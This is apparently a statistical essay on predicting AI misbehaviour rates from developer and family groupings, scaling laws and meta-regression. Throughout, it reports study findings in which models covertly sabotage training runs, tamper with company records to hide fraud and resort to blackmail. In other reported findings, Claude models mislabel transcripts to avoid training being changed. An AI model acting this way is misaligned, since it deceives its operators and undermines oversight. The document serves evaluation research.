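The Opus line has been erratic, so its latest release is a weak basis for predicting the next one. The rate rose by 25 points from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, fell by 55 with 4.7 and rose by 15 with 4.8. Predicting each of those three models from the one before it would have been off by 32 points on average. Using the average of all earlier Opus models would have been off by 27, but three predictions are too few to establish that this small advantage is real.

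Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the next Opus model, is dated eleven days after the study. It describes an audit of about 3,200 simulated sessions, covering about 1,600 scenarios, in which Opus 5 generally behaved better than Opus 4.8 but ignored explicit constraints about as often. The results are average ratings over a broad mix of situations, and Anthropic warns that they are hard to interpret in absolute terms, so an evaluator can't convert them into a rate for this scenario. They give some reason to expect a rate below 25% rather than a return to 42%. This evidence comes from testing Opus 5 itself, and an evaluator couldn't have obtained it by grouping the twelve older models differently.

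### Estimating how much developers differ

Whether to use the 39% for Anthropic or the 42% for all models depends on how much developers differ. Analysis of variance tests this by comparing the variation between developers with the variation among models from the same developer.

To calculate the between-developer mean square, the analyst subtracts the overall average of 41.7% from each developer's average rate, squares the difference, multiplies the square by the developer's number of models, and sums over developers. The total is 0.253. Dividing by five, one less than the number of developers, gives a mean square of about 0.051.

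The within-developer mean square is based on each model's distance from its developer's average. The squares of these distances add up to 0.353. Dividing that sum by six, the number of models minus the number of developers, gives a mean square of about 0.059.

If developers didn't differ at all, both mean squares would estimate the same thing, namely the variation among models plus the sampling noise. Real differences between developers would tend to raise only the first. The estimated developer variance is therefore

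(0.051 − 0.059) / 1.8 ≈ −0.005

where 1.8 is the effective number of models per developer, adjusted for the unequal group sizes. A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice is to report zero. Such results are hard to avoid. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, points out that no unbiased estimator of this variance is always nonnegative.

If the developer variance is zero, developer labels should have no effect on predictions, and the next Claude, Gemini and Grok should all have a predicted rate of 42%. A check on held-out models also suggests that developer labels don't improve predictions. Nine of the twelve models have at least one sibling from the same developer. Predicting each of the nine from its siblings gives a root-mean-square error of 32 points, while predicting it from all eleven other models gives 26. Most of that gap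 comes from the two Gemini models, though. For the other seven, the errors are 22 and 20.

### Why six developers can't show that the variance is zero

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and xAI have one model each. Grok 4.3 intervened in only 15% of its runs, but we can't tell whether xAI's models generally intervene rarely or only this one does. Developers with one model also add nothing to the within-developer mean square, which is calculated entirely from Anthropic's five models, OpenAI's two and Google's two. The two Gemini models account for 43% of the within-developer sum of squares.

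One different result could therefore have changed the conclusion. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had intervened in 19 runs instead of 8, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, the estimated standard deviation between developers would have been 23 points rather than zero.

The estimate of zero is only weak evidence that developers don't differ. In a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed rates, an analyst with this many models per developer would get zero about half the time if developers didn't differ at all, and about one time in five if the true standard deviation between developers were 20 points. An estimate of zero is therefore only about two and a half times as likely with no difference as with a large one. A 90% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from zero to roughly 35 points, which excludes little, since a rate can't have a standard deviation above 50 points.

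Gelman explains that data can never rule out a group-level variance of zero, because the likelihood approaches a positive value as the assumed group-level standard deviation approaches zero. With many groups, the data can at least rule out large values. To show what happens with few groups, Gelman analyzes test-coaching programs in eight schools and then in only three of them. With a flat prior on the standard deviation, the analysis of eight schools gives a reasonable answer, but the analysis of three gives a long tail of implausibly high values.

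Six developers fall between those two cases, and half of them have only one model. The next table compares several values for the standard deviation between developers. It lists each value's likelihood relative to that of zero, along with predictions for the next model from each of three developers. The calculations treat the within-developer variance as known but allow for uncertainty about the overall average.

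| Standard deviation between developers | Relative likelihood | Next Claude | Next Gemini | Next Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.00 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 points | 0.96 | 41% | 44% | 41% |
| 10 points | 0.84 | 40% | 48% | 38% |
| 20 points | 0.46 | 40% | 57% | 31% |

The data barely distinguish the first three rows, and even the last is fairly plausible. The choice of row hardly changes the prediction for Claude, because Anthropic's average happens to be close to the overall average, but it moves the prediction for Gemini by 15 points and for Grok by 11.

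### How the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis averages over rows like these, and the prior sets most of the weights. A half-normal prior with a scale of 5 points, which expresses a belief that developers are much alike, has a mean of 4 points. The mean is still 4 points after the analyst adds the data, and the prediction for the next Gemini is 43%. With the same counts, a flat prior between 0 and 50 points gives a posterior mean of 14 points and a prediction of about 50%.

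Statisticians have argued about which prior to use as a default. Gelman recommends a flat prior on the standard deviation when there are at least about five groups. For fewer groups, he recommends the half-t family, which can rule out absurdly large values without forcing the estimate toward zero. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) calls the half-Cauchy, a common member of that family, "a sensible default choice" for a top-level variance. A half-Cauchy with a scale of 25 points gives a mean of 11 points here. The half-normal has a thinner tail than the half-t, so it puts less weight on extreme differences between groups, as *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) notes.

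An analyst who wants a single best estimate of the variance between developers, instead of an average, could also use a prior that Gelman (2011) describes. Its density is zero at a variance of zero, so the estimate is always positive. This prevents software from reporting that developers are identical just because the data are sparse, but it can't determine how different they are.

A standard deviation of 5 or 10 points may seem more believable than exactly zero, but that belief has to come from other studies of the same developers or from knowledge of how they train their models, not from this experiment.

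Models from the same developer differ with a standard deviation of about 22 points after subtracting sampling noise, which is more than the 17-point spread between the four Opus predictions. Twenty runs of the next Opus would therefore get about 80% of the weight in its estimate, so starting from 42% rather than 25% would change the result by only about 3 points.

### The same developers on another behavior

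Developer variance is very different in another of the study's scenarios, where a company founder asks the agent to help cover up financial misconduct. The researchers counted how often each model tampered with company records. They tested the same twelve models plus Gemini 3 Flash, again with 20 runs each.

The rates were 100% for DeepSeek V4, 95% for Grok 4.3, 85% for both Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4, and 65% for GPT-5.5. The five Claude models ranged from 0% to 40%, and Google's three models were at 65%, 30% and 0%. The mean square is 0.285 between developers and 0.047 within them. A ratio this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if developers didn't differ. The estimated standard deviation between developers is 35 percentage points.

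For record tampering, averaging all the models gives a prediction of 46% for the next Claude Opus. Averaging only Anthropic's models gives 14%, averaging the Opus line gives 17.5%, and using Opus 4.8 alone gives 5%. An evaluator who had dropped developer labels because of the training-run scenario would have made a serious mistake in the record-tampering one. The ranking of individual models also changed between scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest intervention rate in the training-run scenario but tampered with records in only 30% of runs, while Grok 4.3 went from 15% to 95%.

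This is better evidence of a developer effect than anything in the first scenario, but three developers still have only one model each. How the researchers arrived at their scenarios is also a problem, and neither more models nor a better prior would fix it.

### Scenarios refined against particular models

Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they warn that their scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they were testing. They developed the training-run scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did much of the work on the fraud scenario against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for a version of the scenario that would have affected it. They also say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behavior recurs but not to rank models. For example, Opus 4.8 intervened in 25% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 55%,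 but their 95% intervals overlap (11% to 47% and 34% to 74%).

More runs would narrow those intervals but wouldn't remove the effect of selection. Suppose researchers write ten versions of a scenario, and a model's true rate varies between versions with a standard deviation of 15 points. If they keep the version with the highest rate, that rate will be about 23 points above the model's average over all ten. Fresh runs will still show a high rate, because the model's true rate on that version is high. The effect on another model depends on how similarly it responds to changes in wording. If the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5 across versions, the other model's rate on the chosen version will be about 12 points above its own average. If the correlation is zero, selection won't raise its rate.

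Selection of this kind can distort every grouping:

- A prediction from the predecessor will probably be too high if the researchers refined the scenario against the predecessor, because the successor may not respond to the same details.
- A developer's models can look more alike than they are if siblings respond to the same details as the targeted model. If they don't, the targeted model stands apart, which inflates the within-developer variance and can hide a real developer effect.
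- The average over all models mixes targeted and untargeted ones, so it depends on how many of each are in the sample.

The 55-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash in overall interventions could be an instance of the second problem. That gap accounts for so much of the within-developer variance that selection may partly explain why the estimated developer variance is zero. But not every target had a high rate. Opus 4.5 was a target, and it had no covert sabotage and an overall rate of 40%, close to the average.

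An older experiment measured how filtering a test against one model affects related models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took ordinary language tests and removed the questions that were easy for one chosen model, the adversary. They repeated this with 18 different adversaries. Stronger adversaries generally left questions that were harder for every model. On one test, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the filtering most hurt models trained from the same base model as the adversary, and nearly all of them fell several places in the ranking. An analyst who saw only the filtered results could mistake this for an existing weakness of models with that base.

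The Summer 2026 study contains a possible case of the same confusion. The researchers asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions, after telling them that the label "non-compliant" would be used to train such behavior away. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, while four models from other developers did so in 1% to 14%. This gap may not be a general difference between developers, because every transcript showed a Claude model refusing on ethical grounds, and the researchers had picked issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. They caution against comparing developers on this basis and rely instead on changes within each model. When they kept the same transcripts but reversed the stated consequence, the error rate of Opus 4.8 fell from 74% to 3%.

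Selecting prompts on one developer's model can also raise the measured rate for other developers' models. In a 2025 comment quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch described refining hundreds of prompts until Claude resorted to blackmail, then finding that the same prompts produced blackmail in every other frontier model tested. In that case, selection would mainly distort the overall rate. A prediction for a new model might be accurate on the same prompts, but it would overstate how often the model resorts to blackmail in general.

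Misbehavior rates can differ greatly between a selected scenario and a broader set. *Gram* (2026), an audit by Google DeepMind, found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotage. That is far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55% for covert sabotage alone, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies use different scenarios and definitions.

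One partial check is to leave out the two models that the researchers mainly used to refine the training-run scenario. The predictions for the next Opus then change little. They are 37% based on all models, 39% based on Anthropic's models and 33% based on the Opus line, with Opus 4.8 still at 25%. The estimated developer variance remains zero. But only one case of covert sabotage is left in 200 runs, and Google's remaining model has none. The evidence for expecting a high rate from the next Gemini Pro therefore comes entirely from a model that was used to refine the test. Lynch and colleagues propose building fixed, shared versions of such scenarios that don't favor any developer or model family.

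## Grouping by family: scaling laws that borrow across model families

The Summer 2026 experiment had at most five models per developer, too few to establish how similar related models are. Public benchmark scores cover hundreds of models, and many families include otherwise similar models in several sizes. Researchers have used these scores to find out what different families have in common and how much they can infer about the rest of a family from one member.

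### Why one curve doesn't fit every family

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into training it. The usual measure of those resources is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, which is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Developers use scaling laws to estimate how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it. For scores on a benchmark, a common form is

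log-odds(score) = a(f) + b(f) × log(compute)

where a(f) is the intercept for family f and b(f) is the slope, which measures how quickly scores rise with compute.

The simplest way to pool data from many families, a single curve with the same intercept and slope for all of them, fits some families badly. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model, used 4.6 times as much compute as Llama-2 7B but scored 31% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 44% for Llama-2 7B. Phi-1.5 also scored 44%, with about one-seventieth of Llama-2 7B's compute, though it was trained partly on text written by another model and this figure leaves out the compute for generating that text. A curve shared by all the families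 would greatly overestimate BLOOM's score and greatly underestimate Phi's.

Fitting each family separately has the opposite problem, because most families have only three to five models. When Ruan and colleagues tried this with two larger families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, the fit for each family predicted performance accurately on one task and poorly on another. These two approaches are complete pooling and no pooling, and the methods below differ in which parts of the equation they pool.

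### Sharing capabilities across families

Ruan and colleagues introduced a compromise that later work has built on. They assume that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's scores on all tasks, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities:

capability(i) = ν(f) + θ(f) × log(compute(i))

log-odds(score of model i on a task) = α + β · capability(i)

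Here capability(i) is a short list of numbers, three in the main analysis, and β gives each a weight. Each family has its own intercept ν(f) and slope θ(f). All families share α and β, which are specific to the task.

To measure the capabilities, Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to models' scores on eight standard benchmarks. This technique finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family, the first combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

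The second equation has no family term. To predict how a model will do on a new task, an analyst takes the model's scores on the standard benchmarks, converts them into capabilities and applies the shared α and β. The analyst doesn't need to know the model's compute, so the method also works for closed models such as GPT-4.

BLOOM-176B shows what this changes. For a task of unscrambling words, one of the fitted equations is

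log-odds(score) = 2.00 × log₁₀(C) − 6.11

where C is the compute, in units of 10²¹ operations, that a Llama-2 model would need to reach the same capabilities. BLOOM actually used 386 units, which would give a prediction of 28%. But its benchmark scores are those of a Llama-2 model with only about 40 units, which gives about 5%. (This calculation leaves out one math benchmark that would barely change the result.)

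Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicting the other 30. They concentrated on tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump at a certain scale. Predictions from capabilities had a much lower overall error than predictions from compute in seven of the eight combinations of task and method of choosing the held-out models. They also published predictions for future models in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 new models from eight families. These predictions were again better than those from compute, though somewhat off for math problems without step-by-step reasoning.

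This is good evidence that standard benchmarks relate to other tasks in similar ways across families. It is weaker evidence about families as reference classes, because every model in the test already had scores on the standard benchmarks. Such predictions use a model's own results on some tasks to estimate its performance on others, but an evaluator with an untested model has to rely on results from other models.

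In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the main component is largely a proxy for model size and that the capability estimates overfit the benchmarks used. Kearns's alternative, in which size helps predict capabilities and each benchmark measures them with error, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately. The main component can't reflect size alone, since BLOOM-176B has 25 times as many parameters as Llama-2 7B but scores no better on most of the benchmarks. Still, the criticism is a reason not to treat the three components as fixed traits that any new test would reveal.

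### What a single sibling can reveal

Predicting a model that nobody has tested requires the first equation, in which every family has its own intercept and slope. One tested model isn't enough to estimate both. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, solve this by giving all families the same slopes. For each underlying skill, their equation is

skill(i) = a(f) + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × log(tokens) + b₃ × log(size) × log(tokens)

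Only the intercept a(f) varies between families. It represents the family's efficiency and includes everything about the family that size and training tokens don't capture, such as data quality. If the slopes are the same for every family, one tested member is enough to estimate the intercept, and the analyst can then predict how a sibling of any size will perform.

The equation also has relatively few parameters. With three skills and 12 benchmarks, it has 69 plus three for each family. A separate compute curve for each benchmark, with its own family intercepts, requires 36 plus 12 for each family. For 30 families, the totals are 159 and 396.

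Maia Polo and colleagues assembled data on 30 model families, or 53 when they counted base models separately from their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. In the main test, they fitted the equation to the other families plus the smallest model of the target family, then predicted the performance of the family's larger models. The average error was similar to or lower than that of a version that treated each benchmark separately. They repeated the test with the two smallest models, which is enough to estimate a separate slope for the target family, and the results were broadly the same.

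Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, asked a similar question about loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They gathered data on 485 models from more than 40 families, with a strict definition of family: the members could differ only in size and number of training tokens. Their equation is

loss = e^E + e^A / size^α + e^B / tokens^β

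E sets the family's general level, A and α describe the effect of size, and B and β describe the effect of training data. (These α and β are unrelated to those of Ruan and colleagues.)

All five parameters differed a lot between families, which would seem to rule out borrowing any of them. Choshen and colleagues tried it anyway, taking A and α from earlier published work and estimating the other three from a single smaller model in the target family. One model was enough because they used its loss at many points during training. For OLMo, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one with an error below 1%. For OPT, the errors in predicting the 175-billion-parameter model were much larger:

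| Smaller OPT model | Error in the predicted loss of OPT 175B |
|---|---|
| 8.7 billion parameters | 37% |
| 13 billion | 25% |
| 30 billion | 15% |

For comparison, assuming that the largest model will do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18% across families. For OPT, borrowing was therefore worse than this crude rule unless the sibling was fairly large. Choshen and colleagues consider 4% about the best achievable error, since repeating a training run with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Predictions with errors of up to 20% can still be useful for choosing between some designs.

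Borrowing can work despite such different parameters partly because A and α tend to rise together. If the relationship were exactly A = c + kα, the size term would equal e^c at a size of e^k in every family. Predictions for families with very different parameters would then be similar near that size and diverge further from it. The borrowed part of the equation would be safest for models of ordinary size and riskiest for unusually large ones.

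### Partially pooling the families

In Sloth, the family intercepts are fixed effects, without partial pooling. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes them random effects. Models are nested in families, and the families' abilities follow a normal distribution with correlations estimated from the data.

The data set contains 285 models in 170 families, counting fine-tuned versions as separate families. Families average fewer than two models each, so the estimates for each family rely heavily on partial pooling. The equation also lacks the individual deviation e(i) that appeared in the earlier nested and crossed equations. It therefore assigns the same abilities to two siblings with the same size and training data, and treats any difference between their scores as separate noise on each benchmark. It has no natural way to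 represent a sibling that is better than expected on everything. This could make the analysis overconfident about how much one sibling reveals about another.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on about ten models, including Llama-3 70B, Qwen-2 72B and Gemma-2 9B, each with smaller models from the same family in the training data. They computed 95% prediction intervals rather than single predictions, and nearly all contained the observed score. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. Scores on those two don't rise consistently with model size.

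Cai and colleagues describe families as a working grouping rather than a random sample from a population, so the normal distribution they use represents a hypothetical population of the kind discussed earlier.

### Known families and new ones

An analyst can test how well a grouping works for a known family by leaving one model out of the data, keeping its siblings, and measuring the error on the omitted model. To estimate the error for a new family, the analyst needs to leave out a whole family.

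Suppose that, after adjusting for size, families differ with a standard deviation of 10 points and siblings differ with a standard deviation of 5. With one thoroughly tested sibling, partial pooling predicts another member of the family with a standard error of 6.7 points. Without any tested sibling, the family label can't improve the prediction, and the standard error is 11.2 points. Family labels can still show that families vary, so that the analyst reports an uncertainty of 11.2 points for a new family instead of 6.7.

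The four methods give the analyst different information about the held-out model:

| Method | What families share | What each family has of its own | What the analyst knows in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Relationship between capabilities and tasks | Intercept and slope for compute | The model's own scores on standard benchmarks |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Effects of size and training tokens | Intercept for each skill | Scores of the family's smallest model |
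| Choshen and colleagues | Effect of size on loss | General level and effect of training tokens | Loss of one smaller sibling during training |
| Cai and colleagues | Effects of size and training tokens | Intercept for each skill, partially pooled | Scores of smaller siblings |

None of these main tests predicts the performance of a model from a completely unseen family using only its size and training data. Maia Polo and colleagues also try a version of Sloth in which all families share an intercept, and it works well on some benchmarks, but the data they fitted it to still included the target family's smallest model. They say the method's main limitation is that it usually needs at least one model from the family.

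The scores that Ruan and colleagues published allow a small comparison of the two kinds of test. The benchmark is HellaSwag, in which models choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. In log-odds, Llama-2's score rises by 0.68 for each tenfold increase in compute. The "new family" prediction below applies Llama-2's whole curve to another family's largest model. The "known family" prediction uses only the curve's slope and starts from the score of a smaller model in that family.

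| Model | Smaller sibling | Actual score | Predicted as a new family | Predicted as a known family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 15.5B | 3B | 47.2% | 78.3% | 51.1% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 7B | 78.2% | 88.6% | 76.4% |
| BLOOM 176B | 7.1B | 76.4% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 72B | 7B | 85.9% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| MPT 30B | 7B | 82.4% | 81.4% | 84.1% |

The average error is about 3 points for the known families and 11 for the new ones. Almost all of the difference comes from StarCoder, CodeLlama and BLOOM. The first two specialize in computer code and BLOOM in many languages, so Llama-2's curve predicts their level poorly, though its slope is still useful. For Qwen and MPT, whose training was more like Llama-2's, adding a smaller model from the same family doesn't improve the prediction. Five hand-picked families can't establish how large the gap usually is, but they show that a grouping can predict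 well for known families and badly for new ones.

A broader group can help when the family is new. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and StarCoder come from different developers, but both specialize in code. Starting from DeepSeek-Coder's score and using the same slope, the prediction for StarCoder 15.5B is 54.5%, which is 7 points too high instead of 31. An analyst who tested the groupings only on known families could easily miss this benefit, because a smaller StarCoder model's score already reflects the effect of training on code.

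How new a held-out family is depends on how families are defined. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are separate families from the same developer, so holding out only Llama 3 is an easier test than holding out a new company's first model. Fine-tuned versions cause a similar problem. When Maia Polo and colleagues tested a family of base models, they also removed its instruction-tuned versions from the training data, and vice versa. Otherwise, they could have fitted the equation to near-copies of the held-out models.

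### Whether the same approach would work for deception

These papers predict loss and benchmark scores, so their success may not extend to behavior such as deception. The approach assumes shared slopes, family intercepts and a small number of underlying traits, and any one of these assumptions could fail on its own.

Shared slopes are plausible for capabilities because all developers want higher scores and more compute generally raises them. Developers' aims for deception may differ. One might train its models to admit mistakes, while another might reward finished tasks without checking how the model finished them. A larger model could learn either lesson more thoroughly, so deception might fall with size in the first family and rise with size in the second. A shared slope would then average two opposite trends and describe neither family. Size can still be worth including as a covariate,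 and researchers have used it to predict moral judgments, but they have to test whether its effect is the same in every family.

Ruan and colleagues' data show something similar for TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether models repeat common human misconceptions. The score falls from 48% for the smallest Pythia model to 33% for the largest, while in the Qwen1.5 family it rises from 38% to 60%. The Pythia models used much less compute, so the two trends could be parts of a single U-shaped curve instead of a difference between families. Either way, a single straight line can't fit both. These are base models, which developers haven't yet trained to be honest or helpful. TruthfulQA also doesn't measure deception, since a model can repeat a misconception without any attempt to mislead.

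Family intercepts have a better chance of carrying over. Models in the same family often go through similar later training, and in the record-tampering scenario of the previous section, models from the same developer did resemble one another. But later training can also change a family's intercept. Cai and colleagues separate fine-tuned models from their base models because the effect of fine-tuning on behavior is hard to predict across families. In their comparison of Yi-1.5 base and chat models, the chat models were clearly better at following instructions but differed little in other skills. A base model's record may therefore be a reasonable guide to its chat version's common sense but a poor guide to how well it follows instructions.

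Cai and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of how much more family can matter for a skill that depends on later training. For models trained on two trillion tokens, a one-standard-deviation difference between families affects common-sense reasoning as much as a 3.4-fold difference in size, and instruction following as much as a 29-fold difference. This gap exists partly because base and chat models count as separate families, and it nearly disappears at 15 trillion tokens, where the figures are about 4 and 5. But if deception also depends mainly on later training, an evaluator may learn little from a new model's size until someone has tested another model in its family.

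The assumption that a few underlying traits explain the results is the most doubtful of the three. Three components describe eight capability benchmarks well because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. Misbehavior may not follow this pattern. Grok 4.3 was among the least likely models to interfere in one Summer 2026 scenario and among the most likely to tamper with records in the other. If such reversals are common, results from several standard tests of misbehavior won't predict results on a new test, however many models have taken the standard ones. Capability scores aren't perfectly one-dimensional either. Epoch AI, a research organization, has found a second component in them that is related to which developer made the model.

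Data are also far scarcer. Estimating a shared slope for deception would require several families, each with at least two sizes that went through the same later training, all tested in the same scenarios. Many closed families have only two or three sizes, and their developers often don't disclose parameter counts. An evaluator who has tested a small sibling could still use its rate as a starting point for the larger model, but would have to allow that the rate could rise or fall with size.

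## Regression on size, date and reasoning: moral judgments of 75 models

Scaling laws predict a model's capabilities from its size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) uses size to predict moral judgments, which have no correct answers to score. The study compared the judgments of 75 model configurations with those of human respondents. A configuration is a model in a particular mode, so a model that can run with or without extended reasoning may appear twice. Each configuration is one data point in a regression on size, release date and reasoning, with configurations grouped by model family. This is a form of meta-regression, which medical statisticians developed for data sets in which each point is a whole clinical trial.

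### Pooling effects without covariates

Random-effects meta-analysis, a standard way to combine trials of the same treatment, uses the two variances from partial pooling. Each trial i has a sampling variance σ²(i), and the true effects differ between trials with variance τ². To estimate the average effect, the analyst weights each trial by 1 / (σ²(i) + τ²). Large trials get more weight, but the weights become nearly equal when τ² is much larger than the sampling variances.

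Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, with models in place of trials. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers, then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of different social groups. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised a model's score for emotional awareness by 0.049 on average, or about 5 percentage points (p = 0.010). Every model went through both kinds of training, so general differences between models cancel out of the comparison.

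The average effect is a weaker guide to how an eighth model would respond. A p-value of 0.010 implies a standard error of about 0.019. If the seven effects were about equally precise, they had a standard deviation of about 0.05, as large as the average effect. An eighth model should respond much like the average if all of that spread is sampling noise, but about one model in six would respond in the opposite direction if all of it reflects real differences between models.

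Seven models is also a small number for this method. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook that the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow when there are few studies. One correction uses the t distribution instead of the normal distribution. For seven models, that change alone would raise a p-value of 0.010 to about 0.04, assuming the original p-value came from a normal distribution, as is usual.

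### Adding covariates

Meta-regression replaces the single average effect with a line:

true effect(i) = α + β × z(i) + deviation, with variance τ²

Here z(i) is a property of trial i. *Combining treatment effects from mixed populations in meta-analysis* (Wheaton, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two drugs for colorectal cancer that turned out not to help patients whose tumors had mutations in the KRAS gene. Early trials enrolled patients with and without these mutations, while later trials often excluded patients who had them. If z(i) is the share of patients with the mutations, α is the expected effect in a trial where no patient has them, and α + β is the expected effect in a trial where every patient does.

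Leaving out τ², the variance that remains around the line, means assuming that the covariate explains every real difference between trials. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, calls meta-regression without τ² "conceptually nonsensical" and warns that it yields many false positives.

Even with τ² included, a few data points can easily produce a spurious slope. Cochrane advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and repeats the common rule of at least ten studies per covariate. By that standard, Ali and colleagues were right not to add covariates to an analysis of seven models. The rule is rough, however. Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021), in *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls*, note that ordinary regression may need considerably fewer data points per covariate, though it is unclear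 whether this holds for meta-regression. Higgins and Thompson recommend a more direct check, a permutation test, in which the analyst shuffles the covariate's values among the studies many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a relationship as strong as the real one.

A slope between groups can also differ from the slope within them, and the two can even have opposite signs. Suppose a drug works better in older patients, but the average age is about the same in every trial. A regression on average age would miss this relationship, even though it is strong within each trial. Geissbühler and colleagues examined 81 medical reviews that used meta-regression and found that 65% were open to this kind of error because they used averages such as mean age.

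The same thing can happen with model families. In a made-up example, one family has models with 1 and 10 billion parameters, whose distances from human judgments are 1.00 and 1.10. Another has models with 100 and 1,000 billion parameters, whose distances are 0.70 and 0.77. Within each family, a tenfold increase in size raises the distance by 10%. But a single line fitted to all four models shows the distance falling by about 12% for each tenfold increase, because the family with the larger models is closer to human judgments for some other reason. A developer that relied on this line would expect a larger model in either family to be closer to human judgments, but it would be farther from them.

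Wheaton and colleagues describe how to separate the two slopes by replacing size with two covariates, the family's average size and the model's difference from that average. In the example, the family average would have a negative slope and the difference a positive one.

### Measuring distance from human judgments

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. It collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Takemoto gave each model up to 10,000 similar dilemmas, varying nine factors, such as whether the people at risk were young or old, how many there were and whether they were crossing legally.

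For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the probability that the model would spare someone. If a model spares young people 75% of the time and old people 25% of the time, the effect of age is 0.5. The distance between a model and the human average is then

D = √(Σ (m(k) − h(k))²)

where m(k) and h(k) are the effects of factor k on the model's decisions and on people's. A model that differs from people by 0.3 on all nine factors has a distance of 0.9.

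Across the 75 configurations, which ranged from 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, distance was roughly proportional to size to the power −0.10. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has a distance about 21% smaller (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). Size accounted for half of the variance in the logarithm of distance (R² = 0.50).

Takemoto calls this relationship a power law, but the data hardly distinguish it from other curves. A model in which distance, rather than its logarithm, decreases linearly with log size has an R² of 0.47. That differs from the power law's R² by 0.03, but the two values measure fit to different quantities, so the gap can't show which curve is better. The two curves also give similar predictions except for the smallest and largest models.

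### Four versions of the equation

To allow for family, release date and reasoning, Takemoto fitted a mixed statistical model, one with both fixed and random effects. Its fullest version is

log₁₀ D(i) = μ + a(f) + (β + b(f)) × log₁₀ size(i) + γ × date(i) + δ × reasoning(i) + η × reasoning(i) × log₁₀ size(i) + e(i)

Each family f has its own intercept a(f) and slope adjustment b(f), both partially pooled. Reasoning is 1 for a configuration that uses extended reasoning and 0 otherwise. The coefficient η lets the effect of reasoning depend on size. The leftover term e(i) combines real differences between models with sampling noise.

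Takemoto compared four versions, each adding one term to the previous one. The χ² statistic in the table is twice the increase in log-likelihood from adding the new term.

| Version | Terms | χ² | p | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Size | – | – | −126.6 | −112.7 |
| B | Size, date | 0.10 | 0.76 | −124.7 | −108.5 |
| C | Size, date, reasoning | 7.24 | 0.007 | −130.0 | −111.4 |
| D | Size, date, reasoning, size × reasoning | 5.05 | 0.025 | −133.0 | −112.1 |

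BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, works like AIC but has a different penalty for complexity:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 ln L

k and L are the same as in AIC, and n is the number of data points. Each added term raises the penalty by 2 points in AIC and by ln(75) = 4.3 points in BIC. Adding a single term therefore improves AIC if its p-value is below about 0.16, but improves BIC only if it is below about 0.04.

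AIC is lowest for version D, the fullest. BIC is lowest for version A, which includes only size, but the next-lowest version is just 0.6 points higher. If an analyst starts with no preference between those two versions, that gap gives odds of about 1.35 to 1 in favor of A, which is almost no evidence.

Version A has the best BIC only because of the order in which Takemoto added the terms. Adding reasoning improves BIC, and so does adding its interaction with size. But versions C and D also include release date, which adds 4.3 points to the BIC penalty and barely improves the fit. No version includes size, reasoning and their interaction without date. Judging from the published coefficient for date in version D, removing date would raise −2 ln L by about 2.1 and give a BIC of roughly −114.3. That is about 1.6 points better than size alone, and the AIC would be almost the same as version D's.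 Both criteria would then favor including reasoning.

Comparing versions one step at a time can thus mislead an analyst who keeps an unhelpful covariate in every later step. Comparing all sensible combinations would be better, although trying more of them increases the risk of selecting one by luck.

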